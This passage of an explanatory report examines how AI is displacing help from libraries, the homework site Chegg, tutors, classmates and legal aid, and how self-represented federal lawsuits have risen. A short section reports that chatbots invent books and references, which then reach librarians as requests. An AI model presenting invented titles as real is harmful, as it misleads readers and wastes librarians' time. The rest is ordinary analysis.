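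AI answers on Google could explain the loss of search visitors, but they cannot directly explain why visits from the university's own website also fell. Lee and Smith also had no comparison group. They looked at 37 months after ChatGPT's release. An equally long period before the release would begin in late 2019 and fall mostly during the pandemic. Students working from home may have used online guides more than usual then, and if so, visits would have fallen afterwards even without ChatGPT.

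Surveys suggest that students are adding AI to their other sources. *New Journal Article* (Price, 2026) describes a survey in which Lund, Teel and colleagues asked 236 US university students about chatbots, search engines and library databases. Search engines were still dominant, but AI had become an important source, especially for younger and international students. The researchers call AI both a complement to libraries and a competitor. A single survey cannot show how many of these students would otherwise have used the library.

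AI tools also send some people to libraries. In *Understanding Generative AI-mediated User Engagement with Academic Library Resources*, Kim and Stanislaw (2026) counted these visitors at Drexel University in Philadelphia from August 2023 to October 2025. The largest number went to the research repository, an online archive of the university's theses and publications.

| Part of the library's website | All visitors | Sent by AI tools | Share |
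|---|---|---|---|
| Research repository | 159,940 | 2,997 | 1.9% |
| Research guides | 94,937 | 688 | 0.7% |
| Main website | 138,356 | 290 | 0.2% |

The true numbers are probably higher, because AI tools do not always identify themselves as the source of a visit. Kim and Stanislaw also left out search engines with AI features, so someone who clicked a link in an AI Overview would count as an ordinary Google visitor.

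Visits from ChatGPT increased after OpenAI added a list of clickable sources in late October 2024. They rose by 78% in September 2025 and by another 47% in October. Kim and Stanislaw suggest that the release of GPT-5 that August contributed, but students returning to university in the autumn may also have contributed.

Theses and dissertations received 56% of the AI-referred visits to the repository. They are free to read, and each has a permanent page with a clear title and summary, which makes them easy for AI tools to find and cite. Most of the library's journals and databases are open only to Drexel students and staff. In more than two years, only 29 people followed an AI link to the service for asking a librarian a question.

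Visitors from ChatGPT viewed an average of 1.9 pages in the repository, compared with 7.1 for those who came from the library's own search tool. The ChatGPT figure was close to the 1.4 pages viewed by visitors from Google Scholar. Kim and Stanislaw could not count the people who got an answer from AI and never visited. If only 1% of the research guides' other visitors had stayed away for that reason, the loss would have exceeded the number of visitors AI sent.

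### Why counts of reference questions say little about AI

Reference questions were declining at many US universities two decades before ChatGPT. Applegate's *Whose Decline?* compared national figures for 2002 and 2004 and found fewer questions per library and per student. The pattern varied by type of institution, and questions per librarian rose at universities that mainly award master's degrees. This ratio can rise because a library employs fewer librarians, so it is a poor measure of demand.

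The pandemic makes recent trends even harder to read. Median visits per person at US public libraries rose from 0.4 in the 2021 financial year to 2.8 in 2023, according to *Public Library Trends Between FY 2018 and FY 2023* (2026) by the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), the federal agency that supports libraries. Such a strong recovery could hide any visits that libraries lost to AI. In Louisiana, visits rose by another 8.56% in 2024, and librarians answered more than 2.6 million questions, the State Library of Louisiana reports.

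Libraries also changed how people could ask questions. In the 2020 financial year, 82% of public libraries offered online help from librarians because of the pandemic, and by 2022, 57% did. Nearly all of that fall came before ChatGPT's release. Having fewer libraries offer online help could have reduced the number of online questions even if people wanted just as much help.

The way libraries count questions can also make a fall look larger than it is. *Reference stats reporting of Chatbot transactions* (Spears, 2025), a message to other librarians, quotes the definitions of the two main US associations of academic libraries. Both count a question only if a staff member helps to answer it. If a library receives 1,000 questions a month and installs a chatbot that answers 500 of them, its official count falls by half, although the library still answers all 1,000. Spears asked whether some libraries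 were including chatbot answers anyway, which would make their figures impossible to compare with the rest.

NISO's *ACRL Releases Findings on the State of US Academic Libraries* (2026) reports that the Department of Education no longer collects national figures on US academic libraries. For 2024, an association of academic librarians weighted the answers of about 1,400 libraries for the first time to represent the whole country. Differences between the 2023 and 2024 figures could therefore come from the new method.

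No published study seems to have isolated AI's effect on the number of reference questions libraries receive. A researcher could compare counts of questions that chatbots answer well, such as requests for basic facts, with counts of questions that need local knowledge or access to the shelves. But most published figures combine the two kinds into a single total.

### Crawlers that overload library websites

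While AI may be taking readers away from library websites, AI companies' crawlers are adding traffic, as they have at Wikipedia. For *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, Shearer and Walk (2025) surveyed members of the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR), an association of archives that make research free to read, in April 2025. Sixty-six repositories replied, two-thirds of them in Europe, Canada and the US. More than 90% had trouble with aggressive bots, often several times a week, and some of their sites slowed down or stopped working (Amell, 2025).

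The GLAM-E Lab, which studies the online collections of galleries, libraries, archives and museums, ran a similar survey that month. Weinberg reports in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* that 39 of the 43 institutions that replied had seen a rise in traffic. Of those 39, 27 blamed bots and another seven thought bots might be responsible.

Institutions with a bot problem were more likely to answer, so the true share is probably lower. The GLAM-E question also covered bots in general, and many bots hide who sent them. Most institutions had to infer from the bots' behaviour that they were collecting AI training data. Some said the bots did no noticeable harm.

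A person usually looks at one item for a few seconds, then follows a link or leaves. A crawler may download every version of every image on the page and open all the links at once. Thousands of crawlers can arrive together and leave within a few minutes to two hours. One collection normally received about 500 visits a day, but about once a month daily visits jumped to around 10,000.

The University of North Carolina's library received about 15 searches containing the words "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024. On 4 December alone it received 11,329, from thousands of internet addresses.

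These surges affect people who have no other site to use. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, described a university repository that became slow and often unavailable during the spring thesis deadline, when students had to submit their work through it to graduate. The university also pays for the server capacity it uses, so the crawlers increased its bill.

As at Wikipedia, undetected bots can inflate counts of human visitors, which libraries use to show their value. One institution recorded a million visits in March 2025 and reduced the figure to 125,000 after filtering out suspected bots. Another told Weinberg that its board looked only at the total number of visitors. If such a library corrected its count, it could appear to have lost most of its readers.

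### Blocking crawlers can also block readers

Libraries can ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, but many AI crawlers ignore this. Of the 43 institutions in the GLAM-E survey, 32 were taking active measures against bots. Many block internet addresses that send too many requests, and some block whole countries. Crawlers respond by spreading their requests over hundreds of thousands of addresses, so libraries have to block more widely to stop them.

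Wider blocks affect more people. Some institutions refused all visitors from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil. One collection's commercial blocking service mistakenly flagged a school as a bot, and the collection could not exempt the school. Staff there thought most people the service wrongly blocked never complained.

Measures that block bots can also block university students. Students working off campus often reach library material through a proxy, a server that passes on their requests so that publishers recognise them as members of the university. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen pointed out that many library proxies and many bots run on Amazon's cloud servers. A site that blocks those servers therefore has to make exceptions for the libraries.

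Blocking can also make research harder to find. COAR (2025) warned that some repositories had accidentally shut out the indexes, directories and other services that collect research from many sites. People usually find a paper through one of these services or a search engine, so a repository that blocks them may keep its website running but lose readers. In another case Amell describes, a blocking service stopped the Internet Archive from preserving copies of MIT Press's web pages.

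Putting a collection behind a login would stop many crawlers, but most of the institutions Weinberg interviewed were reluctant to do it because they want their collections open to anyone. A login would also deter people such as independent researchers and readers in poorer countries, who often cannot get the same material through a university subscription.

COAR has since set up a website that advises repositories on how to protect themselves without shutting out legitimate users, according to UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026). Goldenberg-Hart's *Dealing with AI Bots* reports COAR's conclusion that there is no "silver bullet".

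### Requests for books that do not exist

AI has also brought librarians questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. Woodcock (2025), in *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, reports that since late 2022 people had been asking Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, for books that AI had invented, without realising that they did not exist. The problem grew in the summer of 2025, after newspapers in Chicago and Philadelphia published an AI-generated reading list that credited fake titles to real authors.

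A request for an invented book can take a librarian longer than a request for a real one. The librarian may find a real book within a minute, but has to search several catalogues and consider whether the reader has misremembered the title before concluding that a book does not exist. The same applies to an invented article that names a real author and a real journal. Kim and Stanislaw summarise studies of management and pharmacy students that raise concerns about such made-up references.

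These requests count as reference questions because staff handle them. AI can therefore both raise and lower a library's official count. Kristan's account cannot show how common the requests are or how much staff time they take.

Librarians have taken on other work because of AI, such as teaching students to check its answers. Kim and Stanislaw describe classes in which librarians gave students text written by ChatGPT and had them use the library to verify its sources. Public library workers want rules for labelling or removing AI-generated material in the digital collections their libraries subscribe to. In Park's survey of 327 of these workers (*AI Policy for Public Libraries*, 2026), only 9% said their library had a policy on AI.

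### Who depends on library staff

People without a computer or reliable internet at home depend on public libraries for equipment and help. Averages from Pelczar and colleagues imply that people used internet computers at US public libraries about 100 million times in the 2024 financial year. Some of these people could use a chatbot on those computers, but they would still need the library to be open.

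Others need a librarian because their question is hard or they cannot tell whether an AI answer is right. Kim and Stanislaw cite a 2024 comparison in which librarians gave more accurate and relevant answers than ChatGPT. Today's models are much better, so the gap has probably narrowed. Librarians still have the advantage when a question depends on local records or on something the reader is struggling to describe.

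Losing some questions to AI would save a small library very little staff time. The median US public library has the equivalent of four full-time staff and answers 2,045 reference questions a year, or about 39 a week. If half of those questions went to AI and each would have taken ten minutes, the staff would gain a little over three hours a week. The library would still need someone at the desk whenever it was open.

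A large library might save enough time with AI to cut posts. The University of Calgary introduced a chatbot in 2021, and it took over half of the questions people had been asking librarians by live chat. This freed the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, who moved on to more advanced work, according to LibLime's *The AI Revolution* (2026). LibLime sells library software, so it has an interest in presenting such projects as successes. Still, Calgary's experience shows that a library can use the time AI saves to improve its other services, though a university that needed to save money could cut the posts instead.

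Library workers in Park's survey worried about AI's effect on their job security and gave it as one reason for wanting a policy. Their worry is not evidence that any library has cut posts because of AI. IMLS reports that public library staffing had largely returned to its pre-pandemic level by 2023, though AI was much less capable then.

Budget pressures unrelated to AI can also lead to library job cuts. About 85% of US public libraries' operating revenue comes from local government, 7% from states and only 0.5% directly from the federal government. A council short of tax revenue may reduce opening hours regardless of how many questions its librarians answer. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS) to reduce its work to the minimum required by law. The order described the cuts as a way to shrink unnecessary bureaucracy and did not mention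 AI.

To attribute a library cut to AI, a researcher would need evidence that AI changed the decision, such as a budget paper that lists chatbot use as a reason for employing fewer librarians. A fall in questions would not be enough, and it could result from earlier cuts, since shorter opening hours give people less time to ask.

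## Tutoring, homework help and students who stop asking each other

A student stuck on a homework problem can pay for an answer online, see a tutor or ask a classmate. AI can replace some of each kind of help, but the consequences for other students differ. An answer site loses subscription fees, while a free tutoring centre loses visits, which may later reduce its budget. When students ask classmates less often, those who still want human help may find fewer people willing to give it.

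### Chegg's falling revenue

Chegg is an American company that started out renting printed textbooks and later sold online homework help. Its main subscription, Chegg Study, gives students step-by-step solutions from subject experts, calculation software and AI. The company reports its homework business as Academic Services, and a smaller business that sells language lessons and workplace training as Chegg Skilling. Chegg gives the following revenue for the two:

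| Year | Academic Services | Chegg Skilling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $639.5 million | $76.8 million | $716.3 million |
| 2024 | $543.6 million | $74.0 million | $617.6 million |
| 2025 | $308.3 million | $68.7 million | $376.9 million |

The decline continued in 2026. Chegg (2026) reported total revenue of $51.8 million for the second quarter, 51% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Academic Services revenue was $30.0 million, about half the year-earlier figure, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). Chegg forecast revenue of $60 million to $62 million for the first quarter and $38 million to $40 million for the fourth. If both forecasts are right, revenue for 2026 will be about $200 million, little more than a quarter of the 2023 total.

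Chegg announced job cuts in May and October 2025 totalling about 640 people, or 56% of its workforce. Chegg's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, attributes the cuts to industry problems, including more competition and students' use of generative AI. The company had 595 employees at the end of the year. Its finance chief, David Longo, also says Chegg's own use of AI lowered its costs, so some of the cuts may have come from AI doing the staff's work.

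### Two ways AI took Chegg's customers

Some students ask a chatbot instead of subscribing to Chegg. Others never reach its website because Google answers their question on the results page. Chegg (2025) reported that reduced traffic had led to fewer subscribers and less advertising income.

Existing subscribers seem to have been more loyal. Chegg (2026) reported in February that Chegg Study still served more than a million students and kept a high proportion of them. But students graduate, so Chegg, like the programming forums, shrinks unless enough new users replace those who leave.

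In February 2025, Chegg sued Google, accusing it of taking material from Chegg's site for AI search results and so removing students' reason to visit (Fortune, 2025). Chegg's shares lost a third of their value that week. On 30 September 2026, the federal judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case and a similar one from the magazine publisher Penske Media, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). Mehta found that the claims rested on an "expectation" and not on an agreement with Google (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). The ruling concerned competition law, so it does not settle how many students AI Overviews kept away from Chegg.

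Chegg's accounts do not show how much of the lost revenue is due to AI. In 2025, revenue fell by 43% in Academic Services and by 7% in Chegg Skilling. Problems that affected the whole company equally would explain only a 7% fall. This comparison is crude, because Skilling sells partly to employers and also competes with AI. But student numbers did not fall by anything like 43% in a year, and Chegg's rivals in homework help, such as Course Hero and Quizlet, were not new. Students switching to AI is the most likely reason for most of the fall in Academic Services.

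### Why Chegg was not a commons

Chegg owns more than 100 million pieces of learning content and shows most of it only to subscribers. When a student leaves, nobody loses free access. Unlike Wikipedia, Chegg did not depend on its readers to become volunteers, because it paid experts to write the solutions. It is closer to what Vincent and Pham call a club good.

The subscribers who remain could still lose out. Chegg now runs Academic Services, its homework-help business, mainly to produce cash for Skilling, its training business. For 2026 it planned to cut capital spending, which pays for things such as software and new content, by 60% and to give Skilling about 90% of what was left. Homework help would then get about 4% of the whole company's 2025 capital spending. Chegg has also been testing new prices and packages for students.

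Chegg has avoided closing by cutting costs almost as fast as its revenue fell. Even so, its preferred measure of profit, which excludes interest, tax, redundancy costs and several other items, fell from $13.3 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $5.4 million a year later. The company expected only about $1 million for the last quarter of 2026. If Chegg Study closed, its archive could disappear with it, because nobody else has the right to keep a copy.

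However, few students may depend on that archive. Much of it is worked answers to standard problems, which current AI models solve well. Some students also used such sites to copy answers, so a drop in subscribers doesn't necessarily mean students learn less. Chegg lists British and Australian laws against selling completed assignments among the rules that could affect its business.

### Tutoring centres and the end of pandemic money

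At a university tutoring or writing centre, a student meets a tutor, often an older student, to work through a problem or a draft. The visit is usually free. If students take some of their simpler questions to AI, those who still want a tutor may get an appointment sooner, provided the university doesn't cut the centre's budget.

It is unclear how much AI has reduced visits to these centres since 2022. Centres count their own visits, but a lower count can have several causes. Suppose a centre's visits fell from 10,000 in 2022 to 7,000 in 2026. If the university had 10% fewer students, that would account for about 1,000 of the lost visits. If a budget cut also removed 1,500 appointments that students would have filled, AI and all other causes would account for only the remaining 500.

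When visits to a tutoring centre fall, longer waits suggest that it has lost tutors, while empty appointments suggest that students have switched to AI. A manager could also compare demand for help that AI handles well, such as correcting grammar, with demand for help that requires knowledge of a particular course or teacher.

In schools, the loss of pandemic funding is a strong alternative explanation for any decline in tutoring. Congress gave US schools about $190 billion in emergency aid, some of which paid for tutors, and schools had to commit the last of it by the end of September 2024. In England, the National Tutoring Programme, which subsidised tutoring for pupils who had fallen behind, ended in the summer of 2024. FEV Tutor, which sold online tutoring to US school districts, shut down in January 2025. The timing suggests that the end of pandemic aid mattered more than competition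 from AI, as does the fact that its customers were districts, not pupils who could switch to a chatbot on their own.

Universities are also adding AI to their own tutoring. D2L's *Students Are Using ChatGPT Less for Academic Help* quotes Robert MacAuslan of Southern New Hampshire University, who wants to build AI into its courses, tutoring and support services. If students there then see human tutors less often, it may be because the university changed what it offers rather than because they chose to leave.

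### When classmates pass on ChatGPT's answer

Informal help among students has no visit counts, so most of the evidence comes from asking students. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities between June and October 2024. Eight used AI daily, seven occasionally and two not at all. Thirteen of the 17 said AI now often came between them and the classmates they helped or asked for help.

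One of the two non-users said that when she asked friends for a "push in the right direction", they sent her code from ChatGPT. Another student admitted to putting a classmate's question into ChatGPT and passing on the answer, for which the classmate thanked them. A third said that anyone who mentions struggling with the work is likely to be told to ask ChatGPT.

These accounts are some of the most direct evidence that substitution affects people who did not choose it. The non-user still had friends to ask, but they no longer worked through the problem with her. A student who wants human help cannot stop classmates from using AI to reply, even if she does not use it herself.

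Students also described why they asked each other less. One missed the camaraderie of struggling through an assignment with friends, but said that if ChatGPT could solve a problem, it was no longer worth taking up a friend's time. Another liked that using ChatGPT didn't require being polite or judging whether someone was in a hurry. Seven students mentioned shame or stigma about using AI, such as fear that others would think them lazy or stupid.

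The effects could outlast a single assignment. Hou and colleagues worry that new students will miss out on mentoring from older ones, including advice they wouldn't think to ask for. Earlier research they cite suggests that students from underrepresented groups often benefit most from peer support. Five students thought AI was reducing discussion or making people's work more alike. One of them still asked friends for their solutions because each person's code has its own style, like handwriting.

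Seventeen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through computing teachers, student groups, Reddit and Discord. AI is also unusually good at the programming exercises these students do. The interviewers asked directly how AI had affected social life on the course, which may have led students to blame it for changes that had other causes. One student who returned after two years away called the change a "culture shock", but most of the others had no similar break that let them compare before and after.

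### Surveys that suggest students still prefer people

In the Time for Class survey of US higher education, by contrast, the share of students who used ChatGPT for academic help fell from 30% in 2024 to 17% in 2025, according to D2L, which sells teaching software. Catherine Shaw, who comments on the results there, says the question was where students go when they struggle to understand a concept. Students preferred classmates, teachers and teaching assistants, followed by ordinary course materials, and put AI last.

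The question leaves out a lot of AI use. A student who asks ChatGPT to write a program or summarise a chapter may not think of that as struggling with a concept. Students may also have moved from ChatGPT to rival chatbots, which would lower the figure even if no one had returned to human help. But another commentator, identified as Dr. Zone, thinks some students say "ChatGPT" when they mean any AI tool, in which case switching would explain less of the fall.

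In a survey of European university students, almost as many relied mainly on AI for help as on teachers. CIVICA, an alliance of ten universities, sent the survey to 72,000 students in November 2025 and received 2,294 responses (about 3%). When respondents ran into difficulty, 33% most often turned to teachers, 29% to AI and 13% to an internet search. Among doctoral students, 45% most often turned to teachers and 15% to AI.

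Students who now ask AI may previously have used a search engine rather than a teacher. CIVICA's summary of the results says AI overtook internet searches within three years, but does not report that students turned to teachers less. If AI mainly replaced search engines, a high rate of AI use would do little harm to human help. The summary gives no figure for classmates, so it cannot confirm what the computing students described.

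The three studies can be reconciled because computing students may ask AI, or each other's AI, for working code, while students in many subjects still want a person's help when they do not understand an idea. However, none of the studies followed the same students from before ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of students' current preferences than of how much help among classmates has declined.

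### Whether students learn less with AI

Students who switch to AI might get more problems right and still learn less. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this in a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Some practised maths in class with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a version that followed teachers' instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. A comparison group had only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI.

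| During the trial | Score in practice, relative to books and notes | Score in the exam, relative to books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot designed to give hints | 127% higher | No clear difference |

On these figures, a pupil who would have scored 60 out of 100 after practising with books and notes would have scored about 50 after practising with the ordinary chatbot. Many pupils had used the chatbot to get answers. The trial used GPT-4, which often made mistakes on the problems. Today's models would mislead pupils less, but they would also make copying more tempting because their answers would nearly always be right.

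The hint-giving chatbot avoided most of the harm, but it did not improve exam results, despite large gains during practice. Good marks on homework done with AI are therefore weak evidence that a student has learned the material.

AI looks more useful when it supports a human tutor. In the *Tutor CoPilot* trial, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave randomly chosen online tutors an AI tool that suggested what to say next to a pupil. The trial involved about 900 tutors and 1,800 school pupils from disadvantaged communities in the US. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic. Among pupils with lower-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

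Neither trial measured what happens when a student gives up a human tutor for a chatbot. Bastani and colleagues compared chatbots with books and notes, while Wang and colleagues compared tutors who had AI with tutors who did not. A direct test would randomly assign students to a tutor or a chatbot and later have them all take the same exam without help.

### Who does worst, and who had no tutor to lose

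Relying on AI alone is probably worst for students who ask it for finished answers and cannot tell when it is wrong, and beginners are more likely to be in that position. In the CIVICA survey, bachelor's students used AI the most for nearly every purpose, trusted it the most and were the least careful about checking sources. Doctoral students used it more selectively, and 43% said they always checked. The survey relied on students' own reports and did not measure what they learned.

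A tutor can notice that a student has misunderstood something and change the explanation without being asked, whereas a student alone with a chatbot has to recognise the problem first. The students who most need a tutor for this reason may also be the most satisfied with an AI answer, since they cannot easily see what it lacks.

But many students had no tutor to begin with. Private tuition and Chegg cost money, and tutoring centres close in the evening, when many people do their homework. CIVICA attributes much of students' regular AI use to a lack of other help that they consider effective and easy to get. Earlier research cited by Hou and colleagues found that some students also avoid asking people because they are afraid of looking foolish. Even a mediocre explanation can help a student who would otherwise have given up.

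The number of students using AI overstates how much human help AI has displaced. Without AI, if 100 students get stuck late at night, perhaps 20 message a classmate and 80 ask nobody. If all 100 ask a chatbot instead, classmates receive 20 fewer requests, not 100.

Those 20 requests could still matter to students who cannot afford a tutor, because help from classmates is free. If friends start replying with ChatGPT's answers, a student with a private tutor can still ask the tutor, but one who had no other human help has to find someone else or rely on AI too.

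## Legal aid where most people were already turned away

Legal aid gives free or subsidised legal help to people who cannot afford a lawyer. Legal aid offices usually have far more applicants than they can take, so anyone who turns to AI instead may leave a place for somebody else.

### How legal aid is funded and rationed

In the US, the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which Congress created in 1974, is the largest funder of free legal help with civil problems such as eviction, debt and divorce. It passes most of its money to 129 independent non-profits. In most of the country, a single person qualifies in 2026 with an income of up to $19,950 a year, and a family of four with up to $41,250, according to LSC's *LSC says $2 billion needed*.

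Legal aid offices turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year, because they lack the resources to help them, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*. Of the people they do help, 29% get full representation and the rest get advice or a brief service.

The Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022) estimates that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. The report came out seven months before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show whether AI chatbots have since reduced the shortage.

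LSC depends on Congress for its income and received $540 million for the 2026 financial year. For 2027, it asked for $2.1 billion. The White House proposed $21 million to close it down, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Again Wants to Cut Legal Aid Funder Seeking $2.1 Billion* (2026). A House committee approved $268 million, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *House advances funding bill*. Federal budgets for 2027 were still unsettled in late November, when *Appropriations Chair Collins Releases FY27 HUD Spending Bill Ahead of Thanksgiving Recess* (Johnson, 2026) gave 11 December as the deadline for avoiding a government shutdown.

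Some schemes also fund legal aid with the interest on money that lawyers hold for their clients. Linda Mulcahy, an Oxford professor, described them to British MPs in the House of Commons Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). One client's deposit may earn too little interest to be worth returning, so a scheme pools the interest from many clients. All 50 US states have such a scheme, and worldwide about 75% of the money goes to free legal advice. This income is volatile and collapsed when interest rates fell after the 2008 financial crisis.

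None of this money depends directly on how many people ask for help, so an office loses no fee when an applicant uses AI instead. The pooled interest could shrink if paying clients stopped hiring lawyers, but that is conjecture.

England and Wales have a similar shortage. In July 2026, the Justice Committee described a legal aid system that "people cannot qualify for or access, and that providers cannot sustainably deliver", according to Legal Futures' *MPs*. The income limit for criminal legal aid in magistrates' courts has not risen since 2009, so someone on the minimum wage may earn too much to qualify, as New Law Journal's *Report lays bare ‘shocking’ state of legal aid* (2026) notes. Some people who qualify still can't find a lawyer. Public Law Project's *No system at all* describes shortages in immigration and asylum work, particularly in the South West.

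A survey by the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, found that unmet need ranged from 27% for injury problems to 40% for family problems. People with an unmet need most often said they went without professional help because they could not find anyone able or willing to provide it.

### How much a shorter queue would help

AI would have to draw away more than 49 of every 100 eligible applicants before LSC-funded offices had fewer applicants than they could help. Even then, people who had never applied might fill the openings.

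However, AI would save little staff time if it mainly replaced brief advice. If full representation takes 20 hours and brief advice takes one, helping 100 clients, 29 with full representation and 71 with brief advice, would take 651 hours. If AI replaced half of the brief advice, staff would save about 36 hours, not enough to fully represent two more clients.

### No clear evidence of a drain

There is no clear evidence that AI is drawing clients, volunteers or money away from legal aid. Offices funded by the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) closed more than 771,000 cases in 2025, and consumer and finance cases rose by 13.7%, according to LSC's *New LSC report shows rise in cases involving domestic violence*. All the closed cases together covered about 1.8 million clients and household members, roughly the same as the 2024 total in LSC's *2025 By the Numbers*. But a full office closes as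 many cases as its staff can handle, so these totals would look much the same even if fewer people had applied.

A fall in demand would show up sooner on phone lines. In Virginia, seven paralegals and two lawyers handle about 18,000 calls a year, and callers wait up to two hours, according to Paladin's *Triage, Referral and Intake the AI Way*. A housing hotline in San Bernardino, California, receives more than 100 calls a day, and many callers wait a long time or never get through, Stanford Law School reports. These accounts show that long queues remain, but they don't compare call volumes before and after 2022.

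One set of figures does suggest that people are seeking less help. Californians sought help for 18% of their legal problems in 2024, down from 32% in 2019, according to *Legal Aid Organizations*, a page from the software company Instafill.ai. Over the same period, the share of households with at least one legal problem rose from 55% to 75%. If the number of problems rose in proportion, requests for help still fell by about 23%. But the pandemic occurred between the two surveys, and the figures don't link the decline to AI.

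Volunteer lawyers and students in law school clinics might also give less time if they think chatbots have made them unnecessary, or they might use AI to help more people in the same number of hours. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to count clients as well as hours, because AI could reduce the time each client needs.

AI is not needed to explain the threat to LSC's budget, since Trump's first administration proposed closing LSC in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Budget cuts could also harm far more people than any drain AI is likely to cause. LSC estimates that the House committee's bill would put legal help out of reach for more than 2.8 million people.

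### More people are suing without a lawyer

The best evidence on how AI has changed legal self-help comes from US federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since the 2005 financial year, leaving out prisoners' cases. The number in which at least one side had no lawyer rose sharply after 2022:

| Financial year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of cases |
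|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | About 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The increase seems to have continued. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 29,323 cases for 2026 as of May. If that covers the first seven or eight months of the financial year, which began in October 2025, the yearly total at that rate would be roughly 44,000 to 50,000.

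Shah and Levy explain the rise with a simple model. A person hires a lawyer if the lawyer's price, *p*, is no more than *V*, the combined value of a better expected result and the effort saved. AI makes it easier to write legal documents alone, which lowers *V* by an amount *a*. People whose *V* was between *p* and *p* + *a* no longer find a lawyer worth the price. AI can also bring in people who would otherwise not have sued.

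The model predicts the largest increase in cases where many people already managed alone, and Shah and Levy found this pattern. Self-representation rose sharply in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, but barely changed in areas such as patents and product liability. In all but six states, the 2025 self-representation count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

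They also ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Among 800 complaints written before modern chatbots, it flagged only one. Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to it at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. But the timing and the types of case make AI a likely cause of much of it.

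*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar break in about 2.8 million federal cases. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by 0.08 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterwards. Adjusting for the pandemic, the district and the type of case hardly changed the result.

### Few of the new cases look like lost legal aid clients

Nearly all of the increase came from people who sued. Shah and Levy counted 39,167 cases with a self-represented plaintiff in 2025, up from an average of 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Legal aid offices often represent defendants, such as tenants facing eviction, so the rise in plaintiffs is weak evidence of whether legal aid clients have switched to AI.

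The number of cases filed by lawyers also stayed about the same, though some people may have replaced a lawyer with AI while others began hiring lawyers.

Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and by 3.7 points in immigration cases. Poor people often need help with both kinds of case, so a large switch from lawyers to chatbots should have raised these shares. However, federal district courts hear only a small part of these disputes, because people usually start with a government agency or an immigration court.

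Many of the new plaintiffs may also have been too well off for legal aid. Poor plaintiffs can ask the court to let them file without paying the fee first. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with such a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. The total number of self-represented plaintiffs rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, so the number with a waiver rose by about 31% and the number without one by about 72%. The number of poor people suing on their own seems to have grown too, but more slowly.

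All of these figures come from federal courts. State and local courts handle more than 90% of US civil cases, including most evictions. Their rules are simpler and their fees usually lower, so Shah and Levy expect AI to have had a larger effect there.

### AI-written complaints have not won more often

Cohen-Sasson also tried to identify which complaints people had written with AI. The study scored 12,842 complaints on how even their sentence lengths were, how varied their vocabulary was, and how often they used words typical of AI writing. Some complaints scored highly even before ChatGPT, so the study measured how much the share of high-scoring complaints rose afterward. The share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people had written freely instead of on a court form.

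Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged free-form complaints and 53.6% of the others. Cases with flagged complaints also ended earlier. Among the few cases with a judgment for one side, plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4% and the others won 8.4%, a difference that could easily be chance.

This does not show that AI made anyone's case worse. People with weak cases may be more likely to use it, perhaps because no lawyer would take them on. The study also includes only cases that had ended. AI use rose over time, so flagged complaints are probably newer on average, and newer cases were included only if they ended quickly. That alone could make flagged complaints seem more likely to fail early.

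Shah and Levy avoided this problem by comparing old and new cases over the same period after filing. They found little change in how quickly cases ended or in the apparent quality of cases brought without a lawyer.

Plaintiffs without lawyers rarely won before AI either, losing 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Cohen-Sasson points out that more people could still win if more sued and the success rate stayed the same. At a 4% success rate, 1,000 extra cases would bring 40 more wins, but 960 more plaintiffs would lose after spending time and perhaps money.

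### Courts have more to read

The average self-represented case now creates more work for a court. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the court's record of each motion, response, order and hearing. In the second quarter of 2025, cases with a self-represented party averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The number of these cases also grew, so their total entries per court rose by 158%.

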